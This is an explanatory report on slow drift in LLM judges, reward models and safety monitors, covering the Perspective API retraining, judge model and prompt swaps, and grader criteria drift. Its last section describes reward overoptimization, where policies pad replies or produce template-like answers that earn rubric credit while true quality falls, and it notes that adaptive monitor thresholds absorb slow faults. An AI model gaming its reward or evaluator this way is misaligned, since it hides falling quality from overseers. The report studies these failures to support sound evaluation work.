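# Slow drift in AI evaluation metrics, reward models and monitors between recalibration checks

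## What drift is and how it differs from ordinary error

Drift is a change over time in the error of a measuring instrument. A kitchen scale that reads 5 grams heavy every day has a fixed error, which can be corrected by subtracting 5 grams. If the same scale reads 20 grams heavy six months later, it has drifted, and the old correction now gives a wrong weight. The software that developers use to score the output of AI systems, steer their training or monitor them for dangerous behaviour can drift too. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers check this software against it only occasionally, and the software can drift considerably between checks.

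### Three instruments and their reference

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare an AI system's outputs. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) worked with a typical judge, which reads conversations between shoppers and an online shop's chatbot and scores each turn from 1 to 5 on bias, toxicity and personalization. Older evaluation metrics, such as formulas that score a translation by its overlap with a human one, also evaluate outputs but don't use a prompt.

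A reward model learns from human preferences. A company that wants its assistant to write better e-mails shows people pairs of drafts, records which draft they prefer, and trains a model to give the preferred drafts higher scores. The assistant then writes new drafts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the model under training the policy. They measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

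KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over replies y that the policy writes

Here π(y) is the probability of a reply under the current policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. KL is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If a model starts at 50/50 between two possible replies and ends at 90/10, the KL is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two models changes the value, so KL is not strictly a distance. For reward models, it often replaces elapsed time as the measure of the interval between two checks, because what matters is how far the policy has moved.

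A monitor is a classifier that checks a deployed AI system and raises an alarm when its score for a case passes a threshold. For example, it might score conversations with a public chatbot and flag those in which a user seeks help with building a weapon. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the monitor flags 80 of these along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%. More than half of its alarms are still false because harmless conversations are so much more common. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the threshold, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

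To check any of these instruments, a team draws a sample of cases, obtains a trusted verdict on each and compares the verdicts with the instrument's readings. The trusted verdicts, called the reference, are usually human labels but sometimes known outcomes, such as whether a patient later fell ill. Because human labels are imperfect, Kleinkop and colleagues advise comparing how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another.

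### Constant bias, noise and drift

The bias of an instrument at time t is its average error against the reference:

b(t) = average of (instrument reading − reference value) at time t

This use of "bias" follows the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement. JCGM defines bias for repeated readings of one quantity, whereas for an AI instrument the average usually covers many different cases. If a judge gives a batch of replies an average score of 0.72 and human graders give the same batch 0.65, the judge's bias is +0.07, which means it scores too high.

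A constant bias does limited harm once someone has measured it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, treats raw judge averages as systematically biased and studies ways to correct them. He warns that when a judge errs differently on two models, applying the same correction to both can reverse their ranking.

Random noise is the scatter of measurements around their average. JCGM describes it as the part of the error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, with an average that is generally assumed to be zero. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of noise but does not reduce bias. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 400 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

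Pass/fail verdicts complicate this tidy division, because there, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, noisy judgments can themselves bias the raw average. Say that 90% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable and that the judge gets one reply in ten wrong, whether the reply is good or bad. It passes 81% of all replies correctly and another 1% by mistake, so it reports 82%, eight points too low. There are simply more good replies to fail wrongly than bad ones to pass wrongly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accordingly describes a judge by two numbers, its true-positive rate (the same thing as recall) and its false-positive rate. With p for the true share of acceptable replies, the bias is

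b = false-positive rate × (1 − p) − (1 − true-positive rate) × p

Drift is a change over time in an instrument's bias or in its ability to tell cases apart. Metrologists use the word more narrowly. JCGM's *instrumental drift* covers only changes in the properties of the instrument itself, and the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, Electropedia (2001), describes *drift* as "generally slow, continuous, not necessarily in the same direction". Kleinkop and colleagues use the term more broadly, applying "judge drift" even to an unchanged judge if its agreement with human graders declines as new kinds of cases arrive. The wider sense suits anyone who has to act on the scores, since the scores are wrong whether the judge or the cases have changed.

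The definition of drift should include losing the ability to tell cases apart, because an average can hide that loss. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) distinguishes two properties of a physical sensor that can drift. The offset is a fixed amount added to every reading, and the gain is how strongly the reading responds to the thing measured. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found an extreme loss of gain in an LLM judge. They had two successive versions of Mistral-Small score the same 300 research proposals, and the newer version gave 93% of them the same score. Its average had also moved, but correcting only the average would leave a judge that hardly separates good proposals from bad.

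### A step, a ramp and a random walk

The bias can move in three basic shapes. In a sudden step, it jumps by a fixed amount at one moment, for instance when a provider replaces the model behind a judge overnight. In a steady ramp, it moves by the same amount in every period:

b(t) = b(0) + c × t

A ramp could arise when a chatbot's users shift, month by month, towards a topic that the judge overrates. In a random walk, each period adds a small random change to the previous period's bias. The changes favour neither direction, but the likely size of the bias still grows in proportion to the square root of time. Engineers model the bias of aircraft sensors this way, although *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) warns that the model holds only over short periods, because a real sensor's bias stays within some range. Similarly, the bias of a judge that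 scores from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.

Researchers on data streams use slightly different names. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a step "abrupt" and a continuous change "incremental", and keeps "gradual" for a transition in which old and new coexist. A provider that sends 10% of calls to a new judge version, then half, then all of them, produces gradual drift in this sense. Each version has its own fixed bias, and the average slides from one to the other. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes the share of the new regime as an S-shaped curve,

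s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(t − t₀)/w))

where t₀ is the midpoint and w the width of the transition. The new share is about 12% at w/2 before the midpoint and 88% at w/2 after it. To someone watching the average, the middle of that curve looks much like a ramp.

For example, a judge scores a chatbot's replies from 0 to 1, and its owners check it against human graders every 13 weeks. They have just brought it into agreement with the graders, so its bias is zero, but the bias then grows by 0.01 a week. By the next check the judge scores replies 0.13 too high, so replies that deserve an average of 0.70 get 0.83. Every decision made in the meantime has relied on scores containing the bias built up by that week. With 400 scored replies a week and the scatter assumed above, one week's drift is no larger than the noise in the weekly average, so no single week looks odd. If the weekly changes had a typical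 size of 0.01 but random signs, they would partly cancel. The typical bias after 13 weeks would then be about 0.036, and it would take 169 weeks to reach 0.13.

Slow change is also harder to notice than its final size suggests. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) reports a simulation of a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold to hold its alarm rate near 10%. A sudden fault of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26% before the threshold caught up. A fault that grew gradually to eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%, because the threshold rose along with the fault. The simulation used artificial noise and no real AI system, but anything that adapts to recent readings will absorb a slow enough drift.

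### What changed: the instrument, the cases or the reference

Behind any of these shapes lies one of three causes, or a mixture of them.

The instrument itself may have changed, since the model behind an interface can be swapped without notice to the people who use the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, score the same responses, about 1,500 answers from an assistant and about 1,500 summaries. With the swap, the average score rose on eight of nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell by 0.008 on the ninth, correctness. The largest shift is a little over half the 0.13 that the 13-week judge accumulates in a quarter.

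The cases may have changed while the instrument stayed the same. A pass/fail judge that is wrong one time in ten, on acceptable and unacceptable replies alike, has zero bias when half of the replies are acceptable, because its two kinds of mistake cancel. If the chatbot improves until 90% are acceptable, the bias becomes −0.08, although the judge errs as often as before. Physical sensors have the same problem, and *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) distinguishes "sensor drift", in which the sensor responds differently in the same environment, from "environmental drift", in which the surroundings disturb the reading. With reward models, training itself changes the cases, since it pushes the policy towards replies unlike those the reward model learned from.

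Third, the reference can change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines that lead doctors to assign a different label to a patient with the same features. Similarly, when a shop shortens its refund period, a chatbot reply that promises a refund 25 days after purchase can become wrong, but a judge still using last month's instructions will pass it.

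A dashboard shows only the instrument's readings, and each average reading is a sum:

dashboard score = quality by the reference + bias

One number cannot reveal two unknowns. Suppose that a chatbot starts with a true quality of 0.75 and a judge that is 0.05 too generous, so that the dashboard shows 0.80. Different events then leave these traces:

| What happened | Dashboard | Quality by the reference | Bias |
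|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| A new judge version scores more strictly | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| New topics arrive that the judge underrates | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| The human standard became stricter | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.11 |

The first three events look identical on the dashboard, and the fourth does not appear there. Li produced the second event deliberately by giving the same judge model a stricter scoring prompt. The average overall rating of the summaries fell by 0.23, although the summaries themselves had not changed. A team that trusted the dashboard might have withdrawn a product that was working well, while one used to such shifts might make the equally serious mistake of dismissing a real decline as "just the judge".

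A fresh check against human graders measures quality and bias separately, so it can distinguish the first event from the second. It cannot distinguish the second from the third, because both leave a bias of −0.01. To tell those two apart, the team needs further evidence, such as the current judge's scores on old items with fixed human labels.

### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard. Changing the instrument is a separate operation, which JCGM calls *adjustment of a measuring system*. JCGM warns against confusing the two and notes that an adjusted system usually needs calibrating again. AI engineers tend to use "recalibration" to mean the adjustment. In this report's example, the owners of the 13-week judge discover its bias of 0.13 by carrying out a check. They recalibrate the judge when they subtract 0.13 from its scores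 or rewrite its prompt, and they need another check to find out whether the repair worked.

In the other sense, which *CalArena* (2026) uses, a classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. This is stricter than requiring zero bias. For example, a monitor might give a probability of 0.6 to cases that prove harmful 80% of the time, and 0.4 to an equal number of cases that prove harmful 20% of the time. Its average error would be zero even though both probabilities were wrong.

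Calibration in this sense also doesn't guarantee that an instrument can tell cases apart. A monitor that gives every conversation a 1% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated if 1% of them are, but it is useless for identifying the harmful ones. The two properties can also drift separately. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates. AUC depends only on the ranking, so monitoring it would not have revealed this drift. Yet a hospital that acts whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would have treated the wrong number of patients.

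## How automated judges and evaluation metrics drift

An LLM judge consists of a model and a scoring prompt. Its bias can shift when the model, the prompt, the cases it scores or the human standard changes. The best-documented example involves a toxicity classifier that predates LLM judges and was used or studied in more than 200 research papers.

### A provider replaces the model

In 2017 Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, released the Perspective API, a free online service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. AI researchers adopted the service to measure how often language models produce abusive text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users stay on an old version and without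 publishing a list of changes.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how the retraining had affected published results. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt for a language model to continue and the sentence's original ending. The dataset's creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023. The number of prompts above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a fall of 46% by these counts, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way.

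The lower scores may well have been more accurate. Early versions of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because they named an identity, and a classifier that stops doing this has moved closer to human judgment. Rescoring shows that scores from 2020 and 2023 are not on the same scale, but it can't show on its own which version was more accurate.

This caused problems for benchmarks that add models over time. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark from Stanford, had ranked 37 language models from least to most toxic, based on the share of their continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. HELM's maintainers scored each model's output only once, when they added the model, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output in April 2023, when HELM was about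 six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models overtook it. Small changes in score could reorder the ranking because the models were close together. After rescoring, 1.8 percentage points separated 17th place from 34th.

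Individual papers ran into the same problem when they copied their competitors' old scores. UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it. This measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The same output scored 23.6% a few months later. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the competing methods, UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the original paper. This would be expected if the competitors' copied scores came from an older, harsher version of Perspective.

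Rescoring only the continuations does not solve the problem. Many researchers did this and kept the published labels that marked prompts as toxic or non-toxic. This made models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and continuations did, presumably because the old "toxic" group included thousands of prompts that the newer classifier scored as mild, and mild prompts tend to draw mild continuations.

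Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all stored text with the current version of Perspective before comparing results. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which gives later researchers a fixed set of scores to work with. But after the shutdown, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective or verify a published score.

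An LLM judge that a team uses through a provider's interface can be replaced in the same way. When Li deliberately switched the judge from a Gemini Pro model to a Gemini Flash model, the typical rise in scores was nearly the same for an assistant's answers as for summaries, which suggests that the new model is more lenient in general. Because the switch was staged and crossed product lines, the result may overstate the effect of a routine update. It also compares the two judges only with each other, so it does not show whether the more lenient one is further from human opinion.

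### Someone edits the scoring prompt

The people who run a judge also change it themselves. Li gave the same model a stricter scoring prompt, with instructions to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. On the assistant's answers, average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four criteria and rose by 0.025 on the fifth, verbosity. On summaries, they fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on all four criteria. Changing the prompt moved the average more than changing the model did for seven of the nine criteria.

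The same instructions had a larger effect on summaries, which Li attributes to summaries having more flaws to penalize. A team that tests a new prompt on one kind of text therefore can't assume that scores will shift by the same amount on another.

Edits meant to improve a judge can still make its new scores hard to compare with its old ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at Netflix, where LLM judges check the short texts that tell viewers why the service recommends a title. A second language model studies the cases in which a judge disagrees with human raters, then rewrites the judge's instructions. After several rounds, the procedure keeps the version that performs best on separate examples. This selection weights rejecting bad explanations three times as heavily as accepting good ones,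 because a bad explanation damages viewers' trust while a missing one does little harm.

On one of the three criteria Kong and colleagues tested, the judge caught more bad explanations with the rewritten instructions but also rejected more good ones. That tradeoff may be right for Netflix, but it lowers the pass rate even if the explanations stay the same.

Editing a judge's instructions can also make it worse. On another criterion, a simpler variant of the procedure used the raters' verdicts but not their reasons. Every rewrite it produced made the judge much worse at rejecting bad explanations, and the original instructions stayed in use only because the procedure keeps the best version. Kleinkop and colleagues likewise warn that a revision that fixes known failures can cause new mistakes on cases the judge used to handle well.

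### Why single scores change more than averages

In Li's experiments, a third of the items could have received a different score even when the average shift was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each criterion, the table lists the average shift, the share of items whose score was unchanged, and the correlation between old and new scores. A correlation of 1 means that the new scores match the old ones except for any uniform shift or stretch.

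| Criterion | New model: shift | Same score | Correlation | Stricter prompt: shift | Same score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assistant's answers* | | | | | | |
| Helpfulness | +0.064 | 64% | 0.88 | −0.152 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Correctness | −0.008 | 70% | 0.86 | −0.120 | 55% | 0.88 |
| Coherence | +0.022 | 83% | 0.76 | −0.092 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Complexity | +0.050 | 73% | 0.59 | −0.043 | 78% | 0.57 |
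| Verbosity | +0.072 | 63% | 0.46 | +0.025 | 71% | 0.60 |
| *Summaries* | | | | | | |
| Overall | +0.048 | 70% | 0.89 | −0.230 | 26% | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | +0.031 | 84% | 0.91 | −0.097 | 66% | 0.89 |
| Coverage | +0.071 | 66% | 0.87 | −0.193 | 32% | 0.83 |
| Coherence | +0.037 | 79% | 0.81 | −0.134 | 51% | 0.78 |

Correctness under the new model is the clearest case. The average barely moved, yet 30% of the answers got a different score. Upward and downward changes cancel in an average, but both reduce agreement. If every changed score moves by one step of the scale,

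average shift = step × (share that rose − share that fell)

share changed = share that rose + share that fell

Human raters had scored these answers from 0 to 4. If the judge used the same scale, one step equals 0.25 after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. The correctness figures would then be consistent with the judge raising 13.4% of the scores by one step and lowering 16.6% by one step, for a mean change of 0.25 × (0.134 − 0.166) = −0.008.

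The coarseness of the scale matters even when most scores change in the same direction. The average helpfulness score rose by 0.064, about a quarter of one step. Each answer's score can change only by whole steps, so many answers must have risen by at least one step to produce that average. Under the same assumption as before, about 31% of answers rose and 5% fell. Part of this movement is probably unrelated to the new model, because an LLM judge does not always give the same answer the same score twice.

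The correlation helps distinguish a shift in the judge's scores from a change in how it ranks answers. The stricter prompt left only 26% of the overall ratings of summaries unchanged, but the correlation stayed at 0.84, so the judge had marked most summaries down while largely keeping their order. A team that rejects every summary below a fixed score could lower that score to compensate. On verbosity, the new model left 63% of the ratings unchanged, but the correlation was just 0.46. If a team uses such a judge to pick the less wordy of two answers, many of its choices will change, and adding or subtracting a constant won't restore them.

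### The judge stays fixed and the cases change

Suppose a chatbot's judge is 0.02 too generous on questions about delivery and 0.12 too generous on questions about refunds. Its overall bias depends on how many of each it scores:

b = share of delivery questions × 0.02 + share of refund questions × 0.12

When 10% of questions are about refunds, the bias is 0.03. If a faulty product raises that share to 50%, the bias becomes 0.07, although the judge itself hasn't changed. The average score may even rise during a bad month for customers, because the judge scores refund answers more leniently. Kleinkop and colleagues list changes in user behaviour, company policies and the mix of cases as possible causes of this kind of drift.

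Jigsaw's Perspective classifier illustrates how much a fixed instrument's accuracy can vary with the material it scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 whichever threshold they chose, so recalibrating the threshold would not have fixed the problem. Jigsaw built the classifier to detect something slightly different from incivility, which explains part of the result. Deployed judges face a similar mismatch when users start to bring them cases their designers did not have in mind.

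Language also changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because people keep inventing new slurs and coded insults that an old classifier would increasingly miss. Retraining fixed some of these misses, but it broke the comparison between 2020 and 2023 that a frozen classifier would have preserved.

### The graders change their minds or their strictness

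Human labels can drift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets and described them. The participants graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a software tool used the grades to choose among candidate checks. While grading, five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing faults they had not foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes *criteria drift*.

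A change in the graders' standard can make a judge much less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs consist mostly, but not entirely, of proper nouns. A judge that follows the original rule fails all 20, and the graders initially agree. Once they relax the rule, the judge's pass rate is 20 percentage points too low. Labels also don't always show that a grader has changed their mind. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, only to be consistent with earlier grades.

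The participants, who volunteered through a Twitter post, spent at most 40 minutes with the tool. Their criteria might have settled with more practice, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because they observed people fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model will produce new kinds of output. Their argument is plausible, but a study of single sessions can't test whether criteria settle over time.

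Graders can also become stricter or more lenient while their written criteria stay the same. Medical schools have looked for this in clinical exams, where an examiner watches one student after another perform the same task. Such drift is hard to detect because later students may be better or worse than earlier ones. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, addressed this problem by using video recordings. During an exam at Keele University in England, examiners scored recorded students in between the live ones. Some examiners saw a given recording among their first eight performances, and others saw it later.

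Examiners gave the recordings an average of 19.9 on a scale from 6 to 27 when they saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late. The gap of 1.3 points is about a third of a standard deviation, which statisticians consider small, but nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were within that distance of the pass mark. The evidence is not conclusive, because it rests on 157 scores by 38 examiners, and when Yeates and colleagues analysed all the scores from the exam, including those of live students, they found a decline of only 0.06 points per student, which could have been chance.

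Scores in other exams don't drift in a consistent direction. In earlier work that Yeates and colleagues review, McLaughlin and colleagues found scores rising by 0.88% per station, or 8.8% over a ten-station exam; Hope and Cameron found the last group of students scoring about 3% lower than the first; and Coetzee and Monteiro found no general trend. A standard formula therefore can't correct for rater drift, but choosing the grading order carefully can limit its effect. If graders label all of the old chatbot's replies in the morning and all of the new one's in the afternoon, growing strictness will look like a decline in quality. Shuffling the two sets together spreads the effect over both.

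### A judge that stayed within the human range

The Netflix judges provide contrary evidence. Kong and colleagues checked them every week during a five-week test on the company's mobile app, in which the system generated hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each week they sampled about 300 explanations, including some that the judges had accepted at once, some accepted after revision and some rejected for good. They weighted the sample towards newly added titles, where they expected drift to appear first. At least three people rated each sampled explanation, and the majority verdict served as the reference.

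The team then compared the judge with that reference on three measures: the share of bad explanations it rejected, the share of good ones it accepted, and the share of bad ones it rejected for the same reason as the humans. They also scored each individual rater against the majority, and required that

judge's result ≥ average rater's result − 2 × standard deviation among the raters

Suppose three raters agree with the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reach at least 80%, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a week with harder cases, the raters might reach 95%, 85% and 75%. The requirement then falls to 65%, so the judge doesn't trigger an alert merely because the cases are difficult for everyone.

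In every weekly sample, the judge stayed above the limit on all measures, both for new titles and for the whole sample. This evidence is valuable because it comes from a live product and fresh human labels. It shows that a judge can keep working acceptably for at least five weeks while the material it judges changes.

The lack of alerts does not show that the judge was stable. In the first of the two examples above, a judge could slip from 90% to 81% without an alert, and one that lost a percentage point a week would have used up only half of that margin by the end of the test. A standard deviation from three raters is also a rough estimate, and one erratic rater can considerably lower the level at which an alert is triggered. The comparison does put the judge at a disadvantage in one respect, because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority and the judge's does not. Kong and colleagues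 say they cannot tell how the system would behave over a year. They have also never seen their automatic re-tuning respond to drift in live use, because no alert occurred.

The reviewers found faults that the agreement measures missed. Some borderline verdicts depended on how confidently the explanation was worded rather than on whether the recommendation made sense. Other faults clustered in particular genres. For example, an explanation might compare two stand-up specials from very different cultural settings because they shared descriptive tags. Other explanations met every required criterion but still read oddly or confused the reader.

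Agreement measures can miss such faults because the raters and the judge work from the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't mention a fault, both will accept an explanation that contains it, and their agreement will look perfect. When a fault recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, and the team re-tunes the affected judges to match. The revision deliberately changes the standard, so earlier labels are outdated, and a 90% agreement rate from before the revision is not comparable to 90% after it.

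## How a reward model loses accuracy as the policy it trains changes

Each training step makes the assistant's replies a little less like those the reward model learned from, so the reward model becomes less accurate. After a while, its scores keep rising even though the replies have stopped improving and often get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or, more loosely, reward hacking.

### Why the errors grow, and why they point one way

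Suppose the company from the first section fits its e-mail reward model R under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer draft A to draft B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the reward model R scores draft A at 2 and draft B at 1, the predicted probability that A is chosen over B is 73%. Fitting adjusts R until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, averaged over the sampled drafts, which all came from the starting model.

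*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that training leads the policy to write drafts that were rare in the sample used to fit the reward model. The reward model that would best fit these new drafts is generally not the one that best fitted the old drafts, but the engineers keep using the old one. Collecting more labels on old drafts doesn't solve the problem, because a reward model can only approximate human preferences, and the best approximation depends on which drafts it has to score accurately. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve will miss the rest of the curve, however many points the fit uses.

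Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which the policy picks points in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the reward model is a tiny neural network. At first the network ranks pairs of the policy's points accurately. As the policy changes, the ranking quickly becomes less accurate, and the true reward of its points rises for a while and then falls.

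The reward model's errors grow because the policy writes unfamiliar drafts, and they tend towards overrating because training selects the drafts with the highest scores. Suppose the policy writes 16 drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation and an average of zero. The highest-scoring draft will then score about 0.5 above the average, with half of that lead coming from quality and half from error. Training will therefore reinforce a draft that the reward model overrates by about 0.25, even though the model has no bias across the 16 drafts.

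Training repeats this selection thousands of times, so the kinds of drafts that the reward model overrates become more common and the kinds it underrates become rarer. The bias therefore tends to rise, whereas in the random walk of the first section it was as likely to fall as to rise.

Selection alone would only exaggerate the improvement, since the winning draft in the example is still better than average. Quality falls when something that raises the score also does harm. For instance, people may have preferred longer e-mails in the sample because they contained more of the necessary details. At first the policy adds details, so both score and quality rise. Once it runs out of useful details, it can still raise the score by adding padding.

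Engineers usually slow this process by subtracting a penalty for the distance from the starting model:

reward used in training = R(draft) − penalty weight × KL

This keeps the policy where the reward model is still fairly accurate, but it also discourages good replies that lie further away.

### The formulas of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton put numbers on the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled the pairs on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimized against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score is the proxy score and the large model's score is the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two formulas:

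best-of-n sampling: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n replies to each prompt, and the system delivers the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 replies gives a KL of 1.84 and a d of 1.35. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

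With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gain that peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. A team that checks at d = 4 and d = 8 measures gains of 2.4 and 1.6. It can see that quality has fallen, but not that quality kept improving after the first check or when the decline began. A team that checks at d = 2 and d = 8 measures 1.6 both times and may conclude that nothing has changed, although the proxy score has risen throughout. These coefficients are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion replies per prompt.

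Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d = 7.4. β multiplies a different term in each of the two formulas, so a value of β from one has no meaning in the other.

A team can't use the formulas to avoid checking its reward model, because it needs gold scores to estimate α and β for that model. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more preference data reduce overoptimization. This moves the peak further out, but the team still doesn't know where it is.

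### Two recent training runs

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the same divergence with a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two replies and writes a verdict on which is better. They used these generative reward models to train policies to write short stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the reward model picked one, and an algorithm called online direct preference optimization (DPO) made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

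Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They saved stories from the policy every ten training steps and later had both the reward model and the gold evaluator compare them. They used these comparisons to compute Elo ratings, as used in chess. Each evaluator has its own rating scale, so changes in rating are informative, but levels cannot be compared between evaluators.

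In one run, the policy and the reward model each had 4 billion parameters, and the reward model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These ratings predict that the reward model would choose the later policy's story over the earlier policy's about 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator only about 15%.

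The ratings are noisy. Over the last ten steps, the gold rating fell by 76 points in this run and rose by 128 in a similar one. A fall of 301 points is much larger than either change, but each curve comes from a single run, and the gold evaluator is also a model. Raychev and colleagues therefore describe the result as a divergence between two evaluators and don't claim that people would find the later stories worse.

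They also varied the policy's size while keeping a 4-billion-parameter reward model of this kind. The two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a check schedule that worked for a small policy could miss the peak in a larger one.

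An LLM judge with fixed instructions can lose accuracy in the same way when engineers train a policy against it. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small model graded answers to medical questions against a list of criteria for each question. The reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to supply the reward at every step.

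The stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions the stronger model's score fell further, dropping about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge cannot explain a widening gap between the two judges' scores. Errors in the stronger judge that change with the policy could explain it, so the researchers also examined which criteria the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected. They found signs of template-like answers. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", and appeared under many questions. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary can get credit for such criteria wherever they appear, whatever the summary contains.

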